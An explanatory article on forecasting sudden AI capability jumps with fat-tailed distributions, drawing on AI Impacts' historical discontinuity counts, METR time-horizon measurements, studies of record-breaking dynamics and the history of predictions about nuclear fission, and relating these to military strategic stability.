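# Fat-tailed forecasting of sudden AI capability jumps and strategic stability

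## What capability jumps, fat tails and strategic stability are

A capability jump, or discontinuity, is an advance in what a technology can do that is far above its earlier trend. Fat-tailed forecasting means predicting such events with probability distributions in which extreme values are rare but still likely enough to matter. Jumps in artificial intelligence matter militarily because states plan their weapons and diplomacy around what rivals will probably be able to do in the coming years, and a large enough jump would overturn those plans. Strategists call relations between rivals strategically stable when neither side gains by striking first or by rushing to arm.

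### What counts as a jump

The usual measure of a jump is the number of years the same advance would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. This measure comes from *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technological progress. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most mental work.) Computer chess, for example, jumped by a bit over five years in 2007.

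AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a metric was rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new machine now scores 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, or a jump of 95 years after subtracting the five that passed. The group counts a jump of ten years as substantial and one of a hundred as large. The result depends on a judgment about the shape of the old trend. If the metric had been growing by a constant percentage from the same starting pace, the same gain would be a jump of roughly 80 years. A metric that stays flat for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once does not count as a jump, because it has only returned to its trend.

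AI has a recent and much smaller example. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which involved exploiting software flaws, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. That is tiny compared with a ten-year jump, but measuring jumps in years doesn't account for how fast a field moves, and seven months of progress changes much more in AI hacking than in shipbuilding.

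An acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate of progress. On a graph, it makes the line steeper, while a jump moves the line up without changing its slope. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports an acceleration on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the speedup starting in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* examined four measures and found that a single straight line, meaning no acceleration, best fit the one built from a set of coding problems called WeirdML. This may be because models get only five tries at those problems and no outside tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on.

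When a new point first lands above the trend line, it is impossible to tell whether it is a one-time jump or the start of an acceleration. Todd makes this point about Mythos in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noting that this single data point might reflect an unusually large, unrepeatable increase in training compute. As a rule of thumb, researchers at AI Impacts keep the old trend after one surprising point and start a new, faster one after two in a row.

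The distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress is even less clear when AI helps to build better AI. AI Impacts observes that this feedback loop is not strictly a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last. But growth could speed up so quickly that people living through it would see little difference. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects merely very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI, probably by years. Progress could still be continuous if the gap were much shorter.

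A smooth trend can also cross a threshold of usefulness. In January 2026 the programmer Willison (2026) described GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 as incremental improvements that had tipped "across an invisible capability line", so that they could suddenly solve many much harder coding problems. The podcast host Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, likewise said that straight lines on graphs do not rule out huge jumps in practical impact. In such cases something other than the underlying metric has jumped, such as the number of jobs that people can hand over to the machine.

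Another kind of jump occurs when a company suddenly releases something it built gradually in private. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in late March that Anthropic was privately warning top US officials about Mythos, days before the model reached its first outside users. According to Epoch AI, an early internal version had scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on cybersecurity, and the April version was much stronger. The public therefore did not see some of the intermediate steps at the time.

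Whether outsiders call an event a jump or an acceleration may even depend on information they cannot see. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarizes an eleven-week investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it counted three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October 2026. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the public models alone are consistent with one step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. That explanation fails once the internal models are included, because the slope itself has risen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses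 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check this.

### Pretraining loss and the time horizon

The size of a jump depends on the metric, and capability has no natural unit. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a rival whose chance of beating you on a maths test rises from 50% to 73% to 88%. Those figures don't show that the rival gained two equal units of mathematical ability. Much of the argument about AI nevertheless relies on two imperfect metrics.

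During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large amount of text. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the resulting base model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts the loss on the company's own code at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability (the geometric mean) given to the correct token rose from about 37% to 47% between GPT-3.5 and that later model.

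The measure has limitations, several of which OpenAI lists itself. Different developers test on different text, nobody knows the lowest possible loss, and the loss does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning before a model answers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored nearly the same, despite being almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, so a flat loss curve does not prove that capability stood still.

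METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. Ordinary benchmarks become less useful as models approach perfect scores, and scores on an old test can't be compared with scores on a new one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that human working time provides a common scale, from one-second software chores to eight-hour research problems. METR times people on each task, records how often a model succeeds, fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The LessWrong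 post *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the recent doubling time at about three and a half months, down from about seven in the older trend.

Single points on this chart are not very reliable. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of its upper limit. The horizon also depends on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. A constant bias would shift the line without bending it, so it would weaken claims about jumps less than claims about replacing workers. Naam's objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*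 is more serious. Using data about real work inside OpenAI and Google, he finds much shorter horizons than forecasts based on the chart imply, and a gap that grows every month.

### Thin, heavy and fat tails

The tail of a distribution is the part that covers its extreme values. Adult height has a thin tail: people of two metres are uncommon and people of three metres do not exist. The exponential distribution, in which each extra unit of size cuts the probability by the same factor, marks the border. A heavy tail is one whose extremes become rare more slowly than that. A fat tail is a heavy tail that falls as a power law, so that

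P(X > x) = (m / x)^α for x above m,

where m is the smallest possible value and α is the tail index. The smaller α is, the more likely the extremes.

Two forecasters might agree that the median capability jump will be worth one year of progress, but one uses an exponential distribution and the other uses a power law with α = 1 and a minimum of half a year.

| Chance of a jump larger than | Exponential | Power law, α = 1 |
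|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 50% |
| 2 years | 25% | 25% |
| 5 years | 3% | 10% |
| 10 years | 0.1% | 5% |
| 20 years | 0.0001% | 2.5% |

The two forecasters give similar odds for ordinary jumps, so a record of many one-year and two-year jumps would hardly help show which of them is right. But the power-law forecaster thinks a jump of more than ten years is about fifty times as likely as the exponential forecaster does. If they learned that a jump had already passed ten years, the exponential forecaster would give it a 0.1% chance of passing twenty, while the power-law forecaster would give it even odds.

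The means also differ. The exponential forecast has a mean of 1.4 years, while a power law with α at 1 or below has an infinite mean. The average of the jumps seen so far never settles, because sooner or later a single new jump outweighs much of what came before. Physical limits presumably cap the size of real jumps, which makes the mean finite but dependent on the cap. With α = 1, counting every jump above a hundred years as a hundred gives a mean of about 3.1 years, and raising the cap to a thousand gives 4.3. With α = 2 and the same median, the mean falls to 1.4 years and the chance of a ten-year jump to 0.5%. The forecast therefore depends heavily on α, which statisticians struggle to estimate from the few extremes on record.

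The wait before a jump, like its size, can have a fat tail, but a fat tail in waiting time means a possible long delay, which is nearly the opposite of suddenness. If we read the same two curves as forecasts of the years until the next big jump, the power law gives a 5% chance of waiting more than ten years and, if ten years pass without one, a 50% chance of waiting another ten. The chance of a surprisingly early jump depends on the other end of the distribution. The exponential curve gives a 29% chance of a jump in the first six months, while the power law gives zero because its minimum is half a year.

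A jump's size doesn't determine how much harm it does. A five-year jump in computer chess injured nobody, while Epoch AI judged that wide access to abilities like those of Mythos, which were seven months ahead of trend, would force software makers to patch flaws much faster or face a big increase in successful attacks. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) links jumps and harm in a toy model. In the model, losses stay at zero until some parameter of an AI system, such as its computing resources, passes a critical level, and then they rise suddenly. The losses have a power-law tail under certain assumptions about how the parameter varies. The model uses no data, and this result depends mostly on those assumptions.

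Every number in the table also depends on the assumption that we know which curve is right. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for cases where people can know or measure the probabilities, as with dice or fire insurance, and called the rest "uncertainty". Where AI jumps are uncertain in this sense, planners need measures that work without a probability they can trust.

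### Strategic stability

Strategic stability grew out of Cold War thinking about nuclear weapons, and it has two parts. Crisis stability holds when neither side expects to do better by striking first than by waiting, even in a very tense confrontation. It depends largely on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive an attack to hit back. Arms-race stability holds when neither side expects to gain from a rapid build-up or fears that a rival's build-up will leave it behind. One can exist without the other. For example, if rivals froze their arsenals but left their missiles exposed to attack, they would have no arms race, but a crisis between them would be very dangerous.

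Missile submarines deter because an enemy cannot find them, so a surprise advance in undersea sensing could threaten strategic stability. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, describes a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, the field would have achieved what would have taken a century at the old rate. The last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines would not yet have sailed on its first deployment, but sensing would already be fifty years ahead of what planners expected by the end of that submarine's service. This is strictly an acceleration, so a navy watching the trend would have some years of warning, whereas a jump of the same size would give none.

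In a crisis, a state that suddenly doubts whether its submarines can still hide has a reason to use its weapons before it loses them. If its rival has the new sensors, the rival has a reason to act before the other side adapts. Doubt alone can create this pressure, since neither government can inspect what the other's laboratories have built but not revealed. In peacetime, the same doubt feeds an arms race. A government that plans only for the median jump, one year of progress in the example above, can wait and respond. A government that takes a 5% chance of ten years seriously may build extra forces and speed up its own AI work as insurance, which its rival will see as a threat. It may even consider a preventive attack because it expects to be weaker later.

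## How often technologies have jumped

To count past technological jumps, researchers at AI Impacts collected about ninety technologies and trends that might have leapt ahead of expectations. They found candidates by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with sudden bends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported the results for 37 trends, from the height of buildings to the temperatures at which materials superconduct (carry current without resistance). Ten events had each pushed at least one of those trends more than a century ahead of expectations.

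### How AI Impacts counted jumps

The researchers had to choose a metric for each technology suspected of a jump. A new cotton gin, a machine that pulls the seeds out of cotton, could be measured by the pounds of cotton a worker cleans per day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth, or the number of injured workers. The choice depended heavily on which data had survived. The researchers excluded metrics that anyone could construct to contain a jump, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street around the time her household discovered a cheap grocery store. About fifty suggested cases remain unexamined or unfinished.

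They then made a best guess, at each record in each history, about the trend up to that point. They assumed a straight line or an exponential unless the data very clearly followed some other shape, and leaned towards the exponential in ambiguous cases. They calculated the old rate of progress as the average between the first and last points of whatever stretch seemed relevant, without fitting a line to the points between, and expressed each jump as years of progress at that rate.

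Many of the jumps this calculation found were unimpressive, because a new point can fall far from any trend line when past data are sparse or noisy. A researcher therefore judged whether each jump clearly broke an established trend, and the group called those that did "robust". Columbus's second voyage across the Atlantic, for instance, was faster than his first, probably because the crew now knew where they were going. The improvement registered as a 1,465-year jump in crossing speed but did not count as robust. The summary tables in AI Impacts (2015), which the group updated until 2021, cover 38 metrics and contain 39 jumps of over a century, of which 14 are robust. Those 14 come from only ten events, since one event can break several trends.

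| Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 100 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
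| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

On average, each trend had one of these large robust jumps per thousand years (0.001 per year). Grace averaged the ratio of jumps to years across trends, so a trend with a short history counts as much as one that spans millennia. About 1.4% of new data points were large robust jumps, and those jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend.

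Several famous inventions caused no such jump. Penicillin did not cause one in progress against syphilis deaths, partly because doctors already had a drug that worked about as well, though it was much more unpleasant to take. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, says that a lesser-known burst of progress shortly before a celebrated invention often shrank or removed the jump that the researchers had expected to find. The two AI trends in the collection, chess programs and image recognition, had no ten-year jumps either.

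Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of growth, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and after the new material of 1987 it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. If the link is real, a jump is a warning of more fast progress to come, though Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it. The link is weaker in the other direction, since six of the twenty trends with jumps had no sharp change in growth rate at the same time. Progress can also stall after a jump, as it did when nobody built anything taller than Egypt's tallest pyramid for nearly four thousand years.

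### What the count depends on

AI Impacts chose its trends because somebody suspected a jump in them, so it offers the results only as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to remove this bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by using 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably had no interest in jumps. After reading about each, Sempere judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps seemed big. Sempere guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which makes 4 of the 50, or roughly 10%.

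Turning that share into a yearly rate requires a starting date. Counting from a technology's first mention in history, the average wait for a big jump is 1,055 years, or about 0.1% a year. Counting from 1750, or from the technology's birth if that came later, and excluding printing, the average wait is 88 years, or about 1% a year. Sempere preferred the second figure and multiplied it by 10%, the share of technologies that ever jump, to get 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' rate. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks because it depends on the starting date and on a guess about how many jumps would survive scrutiny.

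The shape of the old trend can matter even more. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's Great Eastern had a cargo measurement of 22,990 tons, when the largest British battleship a few years earlier had 3,759. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019), the Royal Navy's biggest ships stand in for all ships, because the group had no long record of civilian ones. If those ships were growing exponentially, the Great Eastern was 416 years ahead by tonnage and 407 by weight. But naval tonnage had been growing faster than an exponential. It fits a hyperbola,

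tonnage = 1 / (c × year + d)^(1/3),

where c and d are constants and c is negative, so that the bracket shrinks to zero, and the predicted ship becomes infinitely large, in about 1869. On this curve the jump falls to 11 years by tonnage, and Grace gives 11 or 13 for the two measures of size.

The Great Eastern of 1858 looks enormously ahead of its time on an exponential trend. The data from before 1858 fit a hyperbola better, but that curve reaches every possible size by 1869, so no ship of 1858 can be more than 11 years ahead of it. A small lead on the hyperbola therefore doesn't show that the jump was small. The same kind of cap applies to any trend that an analyst reads as heading for infinity on a fixed date. The hyperbola also forecast very poorly, since no ship beat the Great Eastern's gross tonnage until 1901.

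Changing the metric has similar effects. The Great Eastern was not quite twice as long as the ships before it. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* puts the jump at 41 years, but it counts the years until somebody built a longer ship, which is not how AI Impacts measures jumps. Geometry explains some of the contrast between length and volume, because a ship that is twice as long, wide and deep has eight times the volume. A record-breaking round-the-world flight in 1931 was 11 years ahead of trend if progress is measured in days saved and 40.5 years ahead if it is measured in halvings of the time. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was 1 year ahead by the first measure and 27.5 years ahead by the second.

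The first transatlantic telegraph shows most clearly how the size of a jump depends on the metric. It took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed within about a month. AI Impacts recorded a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate because it measured messages of 140 characters. A ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words, so a metric based on long letters would have shown no jump.

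A large measured jump may also not have surprised people at the time. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, distinguishes between describing what happened and working out what a forecaster would have expected. Before planes crossed the ocean, the growth in steamship speeds could have been linear or exponential. Later voyages showed that it was linear, and at that rate ships would have needed about 500 years to match the first flight. A forecaster of the day who believed the growth was exponential would have been wrong by much less. The second telegraph cable is another example. It was about as good as other cables of the time, and everyone knew that the first had been dreadful. A sensible forecaster would have tried to predict when someone would pay for another attempt, and extrapolating from past message speeds was little help with that.

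### Thresholds and warning

Four of the ten large jumps were in the speed of getting something across the Atlantic. An ocean creates a threshold, because even a very fast plane sets no crossing record if its range is a hundred miles too short.

The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the ocean liner that held the transatlantic record in 1909. If the plane could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships. But planes could not yet fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so in one hop, so they kept getting faster without affecting the record. When Alcock and Brown crossed in 1919, averaging 106 knots, the record reflected sixteen years of improvement in planes all at once. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

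With the missile, physics made the jump almost unavoidable. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so a long range requires a high speed. If we ignore the air and the curvature of the Earth, a projectile that sets off at 45 degrees with horizontal speed u lands at a distance

R = 2u² / g,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Covering the 2,600 kilometres or so of the shortest Atlantic crossing takes a horizontal speed of about 7,000 knots. The record at the time, from 1945, was a plane's 288 knots. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*, the researchers calculate that a missile slower than 2,314 knots would have made a jump of less than a century, but such a missile would have come down within 300 kilometres. The Soviet R-7 of 1957 probably managed about 10,000 knots. By Grace's rough calculation, the time to deliver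 a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from 14 hours to 24 minutes.

The record for delivering weapons across the Atlantic, taken alone, gave no sign of the coming jump. Grace points out that plotting rockets separately could have predicted it, because rockets were gaining speed faster than planes and the speed they needed to cross an ocean was known. A smooth trend in one quantity can therefore help forecasters predict a jump in another, if they know the threshold.

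Some jumps on the list offer no such clue. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record known to AI Impacts was around one mile. It was inaccurate and carried a small payload, and the German army wanted it mainly to frighten Parisians. Engineers may have been able to build such a gun for some time before anyone wanted one. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity much above 30 kelvin, until a new family of materials superconducted above 90 kelvin. The nuclear bomb depended on both a threshold and new physics.

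A reader of Sempere's post objected that a trend can look smooth to a few specialists and still surprise everyone else, and asked whether progress in large ships was continuous for the Aztecs. Sempere replied that the post's judgments had not relied on finding an obscure smooth curve. Radar, for example, went through several versions during the Second World War, but Sempere still counted it as a jump because it improved so quickly and hurt German submarines so badly. The objection still matters for strategy, because rocket engineers might have expected the missile, but a government that wasn't listening to them would still have been surprised.

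### From a count to a probability

Suppose the rate of 0.001 a year is right for some trend. The chance of at least one century-sized jump in a decade is then

1 − 0.999^10 ≈ 1%.

A government has to worry about many trends at once. If it watches 50 independent ones for a decade, that makes 500 trend-years, and the chance that at least one of them jumps is

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%.

A jump in any one technology can be very unlikely even when the chance of a jump in at least one of them is close to even. The 39% figure assumes that a jump in one trend leaves the odds for all the others unchanged. If the 50 trends formed ten groups of five, and the trends in each group always jumped together, the figure would be about 10%. If all 50 jumped together, it would be 1%. The expected number of jumps is 0.5 in all three cases. Correlation makes a decade with no jump more likely, but it also means that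 the jumps that do occur tend to come together. In AI Impacts' own data, for example, the 1919 flight broke both the passenger and military records. Tests of AI in coding, mathematics and hacking often measure the same few models, so their trends are surely far from independent.

The calculation also assumes that the chance of a jump should be counted per year. AI Impacts' other rate is 1.4% per new data point. At that rate, a field that sets a new record every month would have a 16% chance of a century-sized jump each year, compared with 0.1% if we count by years. The 16% is hard to believe, since monthly records are usually small steps, but we can't tell from the data which unit to use.

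The ten-year threshold is also hard to apply to AI. METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every three and a half months. At that pace, a ten-year jump would be about 34 doublings, which would take a model from one-hour tasks to tasks of more than two million years. Much smaller jumps can matter in AI, but AI Impacts has no rate for jumps of less than ten years.

Then there is the choice of reference class, the set of past cases that we treat as similar to AI. The tables from AI Impacts split the trends by type. Among 16 features of products, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, 11 had at least one jump of over a century, robust or not. Among six measures closer to what a product is actually for, none did. A forecaster who thinks of a benchmark score as a mere feature will start from a 69% chance that the trend jumps at some point in its history, and one who thinks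 of it as real performance will start from zero. (Six trends are very few. If the true share were 30%, a sample of six would still contain no jumps 12% of the time.)

An AI Impacts researcher replied to Sempere that a broad field such as "robotics" contains more technologies that could each jump than a narrow one such as "condoms". The researcher thought AI could plausibly be treated as a broad field, which would raise the base rate, but noted that many of the resulting jumps might be irrelevant to safety. A leap in diagnosing cancer seems unconcerning, for example, though a leap in predicting geopolitics could matter.

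### Bursts and droughts

The odds of a jump may also depend on how long ago the last breakthrough came, which a constant yearly rate rules out. Research on new records, a more modest kind of event, suggests this. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, analysed 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine domains, including superconducting materials, protein structures, AI benchmarks, Formula 1 racing and an experiment in which volunteers built wheels. Most of the attempts (5.8 million) came from data-science contests on the website Kaggle.

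Yin and Wang counted an attempt as a record if it beat everything before it, and measured how many more attempts it took, from any given point, to reach the next record. In all nine domains the wait had a heavy tail, roughly a power law with a tail index α between 1 and 2. With α in that range the mean is finite but the variance is not, so a few very long waits account for most of the attempts. Because power laws are hard to identify in real data, as Yin and Wang acknowledge, they also checked whether the current wait stays a steady fraction of all attempts so far, as a power law implies, and found that it did.

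Records also came in clusters. The longer a task had gone without one, the longer the wait for the next tended to be. This makes long-run progress much harder to predict. If records were independent, the counts for tasks averaging 100 records would typically fall within 10 of that average. In the data, the spread grew roughly in proportion to the average, so some tasks had far more records than others in the same domain.

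Yin and Wang explain this with a model in which innovators work through two channels. They treat a solution as a bundle of many components, each with a score. With some probability an innovator makes a radical attempt and draws new random scores for every component. Otherwise the innovator takes the best solution so far and redraws one component until it improves, then moves on to the next. Moving on is what creates the bursts, because a component that nobody has worked on yet is easy to improve. Droughts set in when the current component already has a high score. After n attempts, of which the last Q have brought no record, the chance of waiting at least w more is approximately

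n / (n + w) × Q / (Q + w).

The second fraction is the chance that the best of Q + w random draws was among the first Q, and the first fraction applies the same logic to radical attempts. Suppose a field has made 1,000 attempts. Its chance of going another 100 without a new record is 15% if the last record came 20 attempts ago and 61% if it came 200 attempts ago. The formula doesn't depend on the share of radical attempts, so the model predicts much the same pattern for any field that does at least some incremental work.

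The model also implies that secrecy slows a field down, because people cannot refine a solution they cannot see. Contestants in a series of programming competitions set about 2.3 times as many records in periods when everyone could see the leading entries as in periods when they could not. Where entries stayed hidden, current record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell steeply. Yin and Wang extend this to AI, where companies that keep their best models private can go on refining them while outsiders depend on rarer leaps past a frontier they cannot see.

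These results concern only when records are broken. An attempt that slightly beats the old record counts the same as one that doubles it. The model also measures waits in attempts rather than calendar time, and a well-funded field can make many attempts in a few weeks. The waits can have a fat tail even if the jump sizes have a thin one, so studying jump sizes requires separate data and statistics.

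In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used about 1.74 million product records from the catalogs of two electronics distributors, DigiKey and Mouser. For each of 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked the level that only the top 1% of each year's products reached. They counted a rise of more than about 26% over the previous best as a substantial advance, and consecutive years of such advances as one episode. Of the 63 episodes, 49 (77.8%) lasted a single observed year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year accounted for 79% of the total gain on average.

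These numbers are weaker evidence of sudden leaps than they appear. If every year independently had a 22% chance of a substantial advance, 78% of episodes would last one year by chance. In a larger set of 204 capabilities, advances occurred in only 11% of the years, so by the same reasoning even more episodes would last one year. The 79% figure has a similar problem, because the windows start with a large gain by definition. A 26% rise is also not a jump in AI Impacts' sense, because M'Hamdi and Jeong did not compare it with the earlier trend.

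They also looked for signs of bursts. Across the 204 capabilities, an advance became slightly less likely as years passed since the last one, which fits Yin and Wang's pattern. But the effect was indistinguishable from chance once the comparison accounted for changes in the rate of advances between eight-year blocks.

M'Hamdi and Jeong also tested whether advances could be predicted a year ahead. One model used four facts about a capability's own history. A larger model added twenty market indicators, such as competition between manufacturers and changes in the range of products on sale. For each year from 2005 to 2023, they trained both models only on earlier years. The extra indicators made the forecasts worse in 15 of the 19 years. On average, they lowered the probability that the model would rank a case with an advance above a case without one by about four percentage points. The larger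 model was also badly overconfident. When it gave a 30 to 40% chance of an advance, one followed only 10% of the time. The catalogs contained no sales volumes, prices or costs of switching to a new part, so better market data might still help.

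## Nuclear fission as a test of foresight

The first nuclear weapons were the largest robust jump that AI Impacts found. Physicists had argued publicly about atomic energy for four decades before that, and many of their predictions survive, so we can compare them with what the evidence supported at the time.

### Moonshine and the chain reaction

By 1903 physicists knew that atoms held enormous energy, because radium stayed warmer than its surroundings without fuel. They did not know how to release that energy on demand. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, trace the predictions that followed. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that people would inevitably harness atomic energy, perhaps soon and perhaps after a century. Two years later the British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane predicted that this would happen only after people had traveled to the moon.

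In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Ernest Rutherford's Cambridge laboratory, fired protons at lithium and split its nuclei in two. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit for the energy of single particles), but only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. If each proton carried a million electronvolts, the machine used roughly six million times as much energy as it released. Rutherford had such experiments in mind in September 1933, when he told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked for a source of power in transforming atoms was talking moonshine.

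How badly this forecast failed depends on the wording. Badash and colleagues quote a version limited to the means and knowledge of the time, which was true. In Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968), the editors quote a much stronger statement, in which Rutherford said people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough to make it commercially valuable. His private view may have differed from both. Around 1930 he told the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defence. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) cites the historian John Jenkin, who argues that Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy because he feared a terrible new weapon. If so, we can infer little from the speech about the odds he would have given in private.

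Physicists already had reason to put the odds well above zero. James Chadwick, also at Cambridge, had discovered the neutron in 1932. Protons mostly miss or bounce off because the nucleus repels them, but neutrons have no charge, so Rutherford's argument about wasted energy did not apply to them. Nobody had yet seen a reaction in which one neutron releases more than one new neutron.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that spring, read about the speech in the newspapers. As he crossed a London street, it occurred to him that an element that absorbed one neutron and emitted two could sustain a chain reaction. One neutron would become two, then four, then eight, and after 80 doublings there would be about 10^24, enough to split every atom in nearly half a kilogram of uranium. In 1934 he applied for a patent that included the idea of a critical mass, the smallest amount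 of material that can sustain such a reaction. He later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

Szilard had the right mechanism but suspected the wrong element, beryllium, which looked unstable only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He then wanted to pay someone to test all 92 elements, which would have included uranium, but the chemist Chaim Weizmann tried and failed to raise the £2,000 needed. By Szilard's account, none of the physicists he approached was enthusiastic about the idea.

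Other leading physicists disagreed about the prospects. The Soviet theorist Lev Landau said in 1934 that one would be "all set" if somebody found a reaction in which neutrons released more neutrons. In January 1936, Niels Bohr thought that practical atomic energy looked more remote the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions. Landau's answer has held up best because he identified the discovery that would change the odds. Even Szilard gave up after experiments ruled out another candidate, indium, and he wrote to the Admiralty on 21 December 1938 to withdraw his patent. That same month, two chemists in Berlin found the reaction he had been looking for.

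### From ten per cent to a bomb

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had been bombarding uranium with neutrons. They expected the products to include radium but found barium, which is only a little over half as heavy as uranium. Over Christmas the physicist Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two. Each split released about 200 million electronvolts, compared with a few per event in the most energetic chemical reactions. When Frisch told Bohr, Bohr struck his forehead and said they had all been fools not to see it earlier.

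Clues to fission had existed since 1934, when Enrico Fermi's group in Rome began firing neutrons at uranium. Chemists went on to study as many as sixteen radioactive products and assumed that most were new elements heavier than uranium. This was a natural assumption, because nobody had ever seen a nucleus emit anything larger than an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). But having so many products to explain should have made physicists less sure that they understood what happened inside uranium.

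Fission could feed a chain reaction only if it also released neutrons. Szilard later recalled that in early 1939 he and their colleague Isidor Rabi visited Fermi at Columbia University. Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, and when Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said "ten per cent". Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if they might die of it.

Szilard had a good argument for a higher estimate. Heavy nuclei contain more neutrons per proton than medium-sized ones, so the two halves of a split uranium nucleus start with too many and should release some. Frisch at first argued for a lower estimate, reasoning that deposits of uranium ore would not exist if uranium could sustain a chain reaction. But the survival of the ore shows only that ore does not explode, not that purified uranium wouldn't. The exact number of neutrons released also mattered. Fermi later explained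 that a slightly higher or lower probability of emitting neutrons might have decided whether a chain reaction was possible.

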